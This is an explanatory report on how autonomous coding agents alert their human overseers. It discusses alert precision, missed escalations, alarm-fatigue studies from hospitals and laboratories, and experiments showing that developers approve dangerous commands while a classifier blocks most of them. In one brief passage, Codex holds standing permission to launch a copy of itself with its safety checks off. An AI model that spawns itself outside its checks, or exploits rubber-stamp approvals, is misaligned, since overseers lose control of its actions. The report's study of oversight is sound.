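# When autonomous coding agents should interrupt a human, and how to keep their alerts informative

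## What do coding agents tell their overseers, and what can go wrong?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests code over many steps with little human input. Its overseer, usually the developer who set the task, is responsible for the result and receives messages from the agent while it works. Some messages ask for permission or for information it lacks. Others report that a step succeeded, or that something failed and the agent has already fixed it. If most messages need no response, people tend to stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. They may then leave an important request unanswered or approve it without thinking. Most research on alert fatigue comes from medicine, industry and security. Research on coding agents dates mostly from 2026, and some of it comes from the companies that sell them.

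### Inside a session

The overseer begins with an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, edits a few, runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that starts the tests), reads the output and chooses its next step. Each file read, edit or command is a tool call. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected real sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. In these sessions, the user writes a prompt, the agent responds with text and tool calls, and the user writes again. One prompt often sets off several tool calls. The logs also hold command output and progress events, so an overseer could see nearly everything, though much of the point of using an agent is that she doesn't have to.

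In a permission prompt, the agent asks her to approve one specific action before it runs. How many prompts she sees depends heavily on the agent's mode. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, the agent in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files and run common file commands inside the project folder without asking. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in her place. It blocks deployments to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, force pushes (which overwrite shared code history) and many other actions.

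When an overseer approves a plan, she approves a whole course of work. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project, writes a proposal and, in most setups, cannot edit the source until she accepts it. She can accept and let the work proceed in auto mode, accept and review each edit, or send the plan back with changes. How she accepts therefore also determines how many permission prompts she gets for the rest of the task.

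Agents ask clarifying questions to find out what the overseer wants. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* gives the example of which database to use for a new project. Claude, the model inside Claude Code, writes the question and multiple-choice answers, and work pauses until the overseer replies. Permission requests also pause the work, and either pause can last indefinitely. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on them. An overseer who receives no question in auto mode therefore can't tell from its absence whether the task was clear or Claude guessed.

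An agent has a blocker to report when it can't continue for a reason that more coding won't fix, such as a missing password or a login that only a person can complete. Some blockers are trivial. For example, Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a guide to attaching scripts to events in Claude Code, lists a notice for when a usage limit reset while the computer was asleep for more than about 30 minutes. Claude Code then waits for someone to press Enter.

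An agent sends an error notice when something goes wrong, such as a test failing or a command returning an error code. Error notices overlap with blocker reports because at first nobody may know whether the agent can get around the problem.

That leaves progress notices, which describe work under way, and completion notices, which mark its end. Even a completion notice can be ambiguous. Claude Code sends the same notification type whether a background session finishes or fails, so a filter on type alone can't select only the failures.

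### Interrupt, hold or record

The software can handle each of these messages in three ways. It can interrupt the overseer immediately, with a desktop notification or a push to her phone. It can hold the message for a digest, a batch that arrives at a set time. Or it can just record the event in a log, which she may never open.

Vendors have put a good deal of work into the first of these. Claude Code in a terminal waits about six seconds before it sends a notification for an unanswered permission prompt, so that a developer who is already looking at it can respond first. By default, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, notifies her that a chat session needs input only when the editor's window is not in focus, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*. Claude Code also skips phone notifications while she is typing in the connected terminal. These rules depend on whether the overseer is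 already present, not on whether the message requires her attention. Claude Code's phone settings come closer to addressing the latter, but they offer only two switches, one for permission prompts and questions and another for notices that Claude sends on its own initiative.

More kinds of events can also trigger an interruption now. At first, VS Code sent system notifications only when a chat session required confirmation. Microsoft's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) added notifications for chat responses in general, under a separate setting.

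None of Claude Code's main displays is strictly a digest, but its agent view serves some of the same purpose. It lists a developer's background sessions, with those that are ready for review or need input above those still working or completed. According to Anthropic, each row has a one-line summary that changes at most every 15 seconds while the session is busy, and the developer can read it when she chooses without having to respond. While the screen is open, Claude Code also notifies her when a session starts to need input, finishes or fails, but scheduled sessions notify her only when they need input. An iPhone's notification summaries can also create an unintended digest by delaying push notifications, so a request the agent sent as urgent may arrive in a batch with other notifications.

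Recording an event takes less of the overseer's attention than any other option. Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a script that logs the time, source and path whenever a settings file changes, without sending a message. Codex can export a much fuller log, including which tool calls a user or a rule approved. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, this export is off until the user turns it on.

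The delivery mode matters more for messages that stop the agent until someone responds. Little is lost by putting a completion notice in a digest, but if a permission prompt is held for a five o'clock digest, the agent can't continue until someone reads the digest and answers.

### Four outcomes

An alert is a message pushed to the overseer, as opposed to a record. Each event in a session either needs her or does not, and the software either sends her an alert or does not, which gives four combinations.

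| | The case needs the overseer | The case does not need her |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Alert sent** | Needed alert sent | Needless alert sent |
| **No alert** | Needed alert missing | Justified silence |

Two working definitions follow from the table. Alert precision is the share of alerts that need the overseer to do something:

alert precision = needed alerts sent ÷ (needed alerts sent + needless alerts sent)

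A missed escalation occurs when a case needs a human but neither the agent nor its software alerts one. Neither definition includes justified silence, although most of a well-run session consists of actions the agent rightly takes without telling anyone, such as reading files and running routine tests.

A case needs the overseer if it calls for her judgement, but not if a standing rule could have given the same answer. By this test, a prompt to run the project's own tests for the fortieth time is a needless alert, even though it stops the work. This test is more useful than counting keypresses, because every permission prompt requires a keypress, so that count would give permission prompts a precision of 100% whatever the request.

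Ordinary settings can easily produce both errors. The first example in Anthropic's guide to hooks sends a desktop notification that always reads "Claude Code needs your attention". Its filter is empty, so it fires for every notification type. A developer who copies the example will get the same message when a sign-in succeeds as when a command needs her approval.

According to its documentation as of May 2026, Codex had nearly the reverse problem. A user could have it run an external program to forward notifications, for instance to a team's chat channel, but only the end of a turn triggered this program. The notifications built into Codex's terminal interface did cover approval requests, but anyone who relied on the external program alone would be told when Codex finished and not when it stopped to ask for approval. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex approval requests should trigger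 mobile push notifications*, describes a similar gap, in which the approval button can appear small and low on the screen and nothing shows clearly enough that the task is waiting. The post is one person's complaint and doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a clear example of a needed alert that is missing.

An overseer can count needless alerts from her inbox, but not missed escalations. She discovers those later, if at all, when she finds a wrong assumption in the finished code or an agent that has been idle for hours. A team that judges its alerts only by the ones it receives will therefore undercount the missed escalations.

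### A day with four agents

In an invented example, a developer runs four agents at once. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* promotes this way of working, with the idea that the developer steps in only when Claude needs her. Over one day the agents send her 100 messages, each as an alert.

| Message | Number | Needs her? |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Progress or success notice | 70 | No |
| Error that the agent fixed itself | 20 | No |
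| Question that only she can answer | 6 | Yes |
| Report of missing access | 3 | Yes |
| Dangerous command awaiting approval | 1 | Yes |

Ten of the 100 alerts need her, so alert precision is 10%. Over an eight-hour day, she gets an alert about every five minutes and one that needs her about every 48 minutes. Only one alert concerns the dangerous command, and precision gives it the same weight as a question about the wording of a button. This is a weakness of the measure, so two systems with equal precision can differ greatly in what they let through. The table also doesn't show any cases that an agent should have raised but didn't.

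### Why one threshold can't fix both errors

Suppose the developer installs a filter that scores each message by how likely it is to need her and sends only those above a threshold. If every needed message scored higher than every unneeded one, she could set the threshold between the two groups and avoid both errors. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap. For example, the filter has to score a "permission denied" message before anyone knows whether it is the start of a blocker that only she can clear or a slip that the agent will correct two seconds later by using a different folder.

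When the scores overlap, moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising it can only remove alerts, so needless alerts fall or stay the same, and missed escalations rise or stay the same. Lowering it does the opposite. With invented figures for the same day, a lenient threshold might send her 40 messages, including all ten she needs, for a precision of 25% and no misses. A strict one might send ten messages, eight of them needed, for a precision of 80% and two misses.

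The harm from those two misses depends on what the agent does without an answer. If one of them is the dangerous command, the agent may lose an afternoon sitting idle while the software holds the command for approval, but the harm can be much worse if the software lets unanswered commands run.

Claude Code uses a threshold of this sort, based on a count instead of a score. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, the developer gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks, but the agent keeps working. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer directly. Users can't change either number. A limit of one would interrupt the developer even when the agent was about to find a permitted route by itself, while a limit of ten in a row would let the agent stay stuck on the same problem for much longer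 before anyone was asked to resolve it. In a non-interactive run that can't show a prompt, reaching the limit doesn't bring in a human, and Claude carries on without running the blocked action.

The conflict is only this strict when a single score and cut-off decide which messages get through. Better information about each case reduces the overlap, which can make both errors less common. The developer can also set different thresholds for different kinds of message, so that a request to run a destructive command gets through on slight suspicion and a progress notice almost never does. A third option is to use two thresholds and collect the messages that fall between them in a digest, so that a doubtful message that doesn't hold up the agent reaches her a few hours late instead of not at all.

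## What do people do when most alerts need no response?

How people treat an alert depends partly on how often alerts of that kind are right. When the danger is rare, even a very good detector's alerts are usually false. Suppose a team's agents take 100,000 actions, 1 in 1,000 of them dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous actions but also flags 5% of the safe ones. These invented figures give the following counts.

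| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| **Flagged** | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts are real, so alert precision is about 2%, and the developer gets roughly 50 false alerts for each real one. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous actions that the detector catches and *f* the share of safe actions that it flags, then

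alert precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every dangerous action would raise the detector's precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Cutting false flags from 5% of safe actions to 1% would raise it to about 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,000 safe actions. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since this detector classifies 95% of all actions correctly. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that true warnings are often a small share of the total, even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds.

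### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive-care monitors produce many such alerts. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients at a San Francisco medical center over 31 days. The audible alarms alone came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart-rhythm disturbance with the recorded heart traces and other readings, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills quickly without treatment, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow heartbeat.

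Many of the true alarms didn't need a response either. Under the guideline Drew and colleagues used, ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, calls for drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, they counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm, of which only 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, so a nurse could not safely ignore the whole category.

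Some of the unnecessary alarms had simple causes. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, and the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. That patient set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms and, counting other types, averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150, but nobody did. In another case, six of a patient's seven heart traces looked like a lethal rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues think the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The system already had the seventh trace, which would have prevented the false alarm, but it was not one of the two shown on the bedside screen.

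Drew and colleagues counted alarms without recording how nurses responded, so their figures measure how noisy the wards were, not how the noise affected the staff. As evidence of harm, they cite a patient's death at a medical center that was widely reported in 2010. The patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit could recall hearing, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. This is a single case, so it can't establish how often such deaths happen.

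### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

An alerting system affects what people do both when it sounds and when it is quiet. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. A developer complies when she stops to examine a flagged command. She relies on the system when she does other work and doesn't check on the agent until an alert arrives.

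If people went strictly by the odds, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. In the invented example, about 98% of the alerts are false, so the developer has good reason to doubt them. But only about 1 in 95,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, so the developer has almost no reason to doubt that an unflagged action is safe.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge, which was hard to read by design, and pressing a key when its value left a safe range. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure:

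- A perfect aid caught all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- A false-alarm-prone aid also caught all 40 but gave 32 false alarms.
- A miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Group | Average time to report a failure when the aid correctly raised an alert | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
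| :- | -: | -: |
| No aid | 0.91 s (no alert to respond to) | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Miss-prone aid | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

False alarms damaged compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its true alerts, but they took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge first. Even so, the students agreed with 35% of the false alarms and did worse on the gauge task than students who had no aid. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid, and because they watched the gauge themselves, they went along with only 5% of its misses.

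More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance, the only response that misses had reduced. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was quiet. But students in this group tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid even before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway.

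Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may conclude from false alarms that the aid is generally bad, because a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. They also suggest that the number of interruptions may have been distracting, since this aid spoke in 72 of the 80 trials. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Their broader claim that false alarms do more harm than misses holds for the gauge task, but the difference in tracking error between the two unreliable aids was not statistically significant. Each group had only eight students, and they excluded one student for unusually poor tracking.

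An aid can be worth having even if it is imperfect. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's ability to detect a signal, though they also note that people with such aids often fall well short of the best possible performance. These percentages are hard to apply to a coding agent's alerts, because an aid can be right about most cases even when most of its alerts are wrong. The invented detector at the start of this section, for example, is right 95% of the time, but only 2% of its alerts are correct.

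### How often people respond

With enough false alarms, people begin to leave some alerts unanswered, which is a more serious form of non-compliance than responding a few seconds late. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to all or none.

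Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms are impossible to tell apart. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real. A person who answers a random quarter of them will catch about six real ones and waste about 19 responses. If a missed alarm does much more harm than a wasted response, she should answer them all, and if it does very little harm, she should answer none. Answering some at random is never better than the better of these two options. At a precision of 2%, someone who matched would examine only about two of the 99 real alerts in the invented example, although this extrapolates well beyond the experiment, where the lowest share of real alarms was 25%.

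Nurses do much better than this, apparently because alarms and patients give them other information. Researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50, or about 0.4%, were critical. The nurses took around ten minutes to respond to a typical alarm and about one minute, on average, to respond to a critical one. They hadn't stopped responding to critical alarms, even though precision was far below anything in the laboratory studies. However, the average doesn't show whether any critical alarm went unanswered for much longer than a minute, and 50 alarms is a small sample for judging rare failures.

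This is a reason to be less sure that noisy alerts simply make people stop listening. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a smaller pilot by researchers at the same hospital, found that nurses responded more slowly after more exposure to alarms that needed no action. But Bonafide and colleagues described the work as exploratory, with a sample too small for the statistical models that would separate exposure from other influences. They also wrote that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals.

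Later research is mostly consistent with the pilot. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review from March 2026, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms, and staff sometimes ignored them, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse. The count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it shows that negative effects are commonly reported but not how large they are.

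### Habituation, discounting and overload

A developer might approve a prompt without reading it for several reasons, and the log would show the same quick approval in each case. She may hardly notice the box because she has seen it so often (habituation). She may have learned that such requests are nearly always harmless and decided not to spend time on them (discounting). Or she may have received six requests while fixing something else and been unable to give each one proper attention (overload).

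A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A new colour or layout might make a familiar prompt noticeable again, but someone who has correctly worked out that 98% of such prompts are harmless will still discount it. More precise alerts should reduce discounting, but they won't be enough for a person who gets ten well-founded questions in five minutes.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate some of these causes. They used 3.5 years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software issued about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 0.0% of the drug warnings, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the reminders, with a median acceptance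 rate of about 19%, are more informative.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. This effect compounds, so a clinician who got two more reminders per visit than a colleague would be about half as likely to accept one (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Workload, counted as patients or visits per year, had no measurable effect.

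The result for reminders per visit looks like overload, but the result for repeats looks more like discounting, since a reminder that a clinician has already rejected often contains nothing new. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues treat both results as signs of what they call cognitive overload, but their data can't fully separate overload from discounting. The study also compares clinicians with one another instead of changing the number of reminders each one received. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may have differed in other ways, even though the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had.

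Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians had been getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders is a small sample and the clinicians were already getting thousands a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general long before. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

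Research on overload is mixed too. Ancker and colleagues describe a trial of public-health messages in which each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that recipients remembered what a message had said. But they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts clinicians received and the share they overrode.

The Philadelphia nurses show how several causes can operate at once. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, which fits overload, or if they had earlier dealt with an alarm that needed intervention, which fits discounting. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, perhaps because they hadn't yet become habituated or hadn't yet learned which alarms to discount. Nurses were slower late in a shift, which may be ordinary tiredness,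 and a break would help with that more than a better alarm would.

### When is a dismissal a sign of fatigue?

Most of the hospital studies measure how often clinicians override an alert, either by dismissing it or by carrying on in spite of it. Two reviews from 2026 disagree about what a high override rate means. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* counts it as one part of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating the two, because a clinician may override an alert when it is a duplicate, when she knows of an exception, or when she has another good clinical reason. The warning seems right. Ancker and colleagues studied more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand whether each override was justified, so their results show when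 clinicians accept fewer alerts but not when they make more mistakes. Likewise, a developer who approves the fortieth run of the project's own tests in half a second has probably made the right decision.

Asking people whether they feel fatigued can make a system that everyone ignores look healthy. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, one participant reported no fatigue from the record system's alerts because staff had stopped relying on them. Even a correct alert can be a nuisance if it appears when someone is trying to do something else. Participants in the same study said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose.

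Override rates are also a poor way to judge a remedy. After one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. Removing alerts that people mostly overrode would have lowered the rate somewhat even if pharmacists had responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. To show that attention had improved, the hospital would need to compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the change.

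Training gives similarly modest results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61% of alarms without investigating the cause before a manual on handling alarms was introduced, and 53% afterwards. More than half of the alarms still got no proper response, as one would expect if the main problem were the alarms rather than the nurses' knowledge.

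Ancker and colleagues think removing repeated alerts for the same patient is promising and feasible, and their data support it better than changing how alerts look. Other proposals include ranking alerts in tiers, requiring clinicians to give a reason before overriding a serious alert, and using software that suppresses alerts based on each person's past responses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems*, a review, reports that each has proved feasible at single sites. Suppressing alerts based on past responses would be risky for coding agents. If a tired developer approves everything, software trained on her responses will treat all those requests as ones she doesn't need to see.

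### What carries over to developers

The base-rate calculation is arithmetic, so it applies unchanged to coding agents. A team needs to estimate how often its agents attempt something dangerous, how many of those attempts its detector catches, and how many safe actions the detector flags. Developers probably discount alerts too. Students in a laboratory and nurses on a ward both responded according to how often earlier alarms had been worth answering, and there is no obvious reason developers would differ.

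Fatigue from permission prompts is likely to show up as fast approvals rather than unanswered alerts. A nurse who ignores an alarm can carry on with her work, but a developer who ignores a permission prompt leaves the agent waiting, and the easiest way to get rid of the prompt is to approve it. The response rates from alarm studies therefore can't predict how many dangerous commands a developer would approve. For permission prompts, compliance has to mean examining the request, not just answering it.

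Unlike the nurses and laboratory students, developers have a stake in how they answer an agent's request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent pursues her own goal while also overseeing the agent's work. She wants the feature finished, and each approval brings that closer, while the harm from a careless approval may come much later or not at all. Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated approvals lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on automation research, so it gives a good reason to expect this problem in developers but doesn't measure it. They also warn that poor oversight can affect the AI systems themselves when companies use people's interactions for further training, a risk that doesn't arise with a heart monitor whose alarm rules are fixed.

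One advantage of the double role is that a developer can often change her own alert settings the same afternoon. But she can also switch the prompts off, and people who can fix a noisy setting don't always do it, as the patient with 211 alarms an hour shows.

Developers get worse feedback than laboratory participants. In Dixon and colleagues' study, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right. A developer who approves a harmful command may find the damage weeks later and never connect it with the prompt. Meanwhile, her approvals seem to have no consequences, so she may come to think the prompts are even less reliable than they are.

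A developer may also have less information when an alert arrives. The Philadelphia nurses could recognise alarms for lethal heart rhythms and responded to them faster. A developer can't pick out a dangerous command from a desktop notification that always has the same text, like the first example in Anthropic's guide to hooks. A student could check the gauge in a second or two, but a developer may have to read a script to find out what a command will delete.

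## Do developers read what coding agents ask them to approve?

Developers approve nearly every permission prompt they get. An August 2026 experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many would approve a dangerous one too. In the same article, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the developer.

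### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

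Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
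| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap between 800 and six is far too large to be chance. The testers would also have added little as a second check. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, although six cases are too few to say much about them.

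These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% means little without a rate of false blocks, which Anthropic's article doesn't give for this experiment. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. So the classifier's high score probably doesn't come from blocking almost everything, though the two tests used different commands.

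It is less clear how well the testers represent developers at work. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text and as paid developers in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement. They weren't working on their own code. Approving a destructive command in somebody else's test environment is a smaller mistake than approving it on a company's live database, so they may have been less careful than usual. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The results don't show which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their daily work. It is better evidence that a person can answer a permission prompt without noticing what it contains.

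### Did the testers get tired?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may well explain the testers' drop, but the design as Anthropic describes it doesn't establish that.

Each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two percentages compare different people rather than the same people over time. We could attribute the difference to the earlier prompts if the researchers had randomly chosen how many prompts each tester would answer before the dangerous one, and every tester had got that far. Anthropic doesn't say how they chose the timing. If it wasn't random, the late group could contain more careless people, because someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner. Long sessions may also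 have involved harder tasks, which left less attention for the prompts. The classifier's flat rate is evidence against one other explanation, that the later commands were harder to recognise.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in refusals, it explains few of the misses. Had the testers refused at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of only 36 when they approved 910. The other misses need a cause that was already present early in the session. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work (habituation), or they may not have understood shell commands well enough to see the danger. Some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Shorter sessions alone would therefore address only a small part of the problem.

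### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. The company's earlier engineering article gave 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether developers read the prompts. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts deserve a refusal. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. On average, the second developer stops only about one of the 30 prompts that deserve a refusal. If fewer than 30 deserve one, the careful developer's approval rate will be higher than 97%.

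The share of dangerous requests is probably low. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents, Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made by customers' software and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Those calls weren't permission prompts, and a reversible action can still be harmful, so the figure is only a rough guide. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it gets, more than Claude Code's users do, and fatigue can't be the reason.

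Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. The higher rate shows that they are willing to object when they have a reason to, but the difference isn't a clean measure of attention, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes to it. A developer who mostly likes a plan but wants a different file layout will send it back, whereas a request to run the tests rarely needs revising. Plans also arrive less often and cover more decisions.

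Settings files are stronger evidence that many developers don't want to read individual requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given, a developer who allows every Python command has allowed nearly anything the agent can write in Python, including a script that deletes her files.

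A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Developers in those sessions have almost no approval requests to read, so approval fatigue in the strict sense can't occur, though it may be why they switched the checks off. Some of these sessions may be sensible, for instance if the agent runs on a disposable machine with no access to anything valuable, but Anthropic's percentages don't separate them from the reckless ones.

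The same thing happens inside OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of the company's Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safety checks off.

Evidence from outside the two companies is thinner. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey asked about seven types, so that figure includes developers who did this for only one harmless type. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%) and unsafe commands (62%), but those who knew of more incidents didn't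 report more careful approval, even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers in safety-critical settings reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how many dangerous commands anyone missed. Still, they make it unlikely that warning developers about the risks will be enough to get them to read the prompts.

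### Watching the work instead of approving each step

A developer who stops reading prompts may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the next time Claude stops.

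Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to automatic mode itself. A developer who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt in manual mode but has to interrupt in automatic mode, so interruptions could rise even if she was watching just as closely before. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which need more human input. The group that reaches 750 sessions also excludes anyone who gave up on the tool earlier.

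Users mostly interrupt Claude to steer the work. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. A correction could include stopping a dangerous command, but the study doesn't count those separately, so a higher rate of interruption can't show that experienced users catch more of what matters for security.

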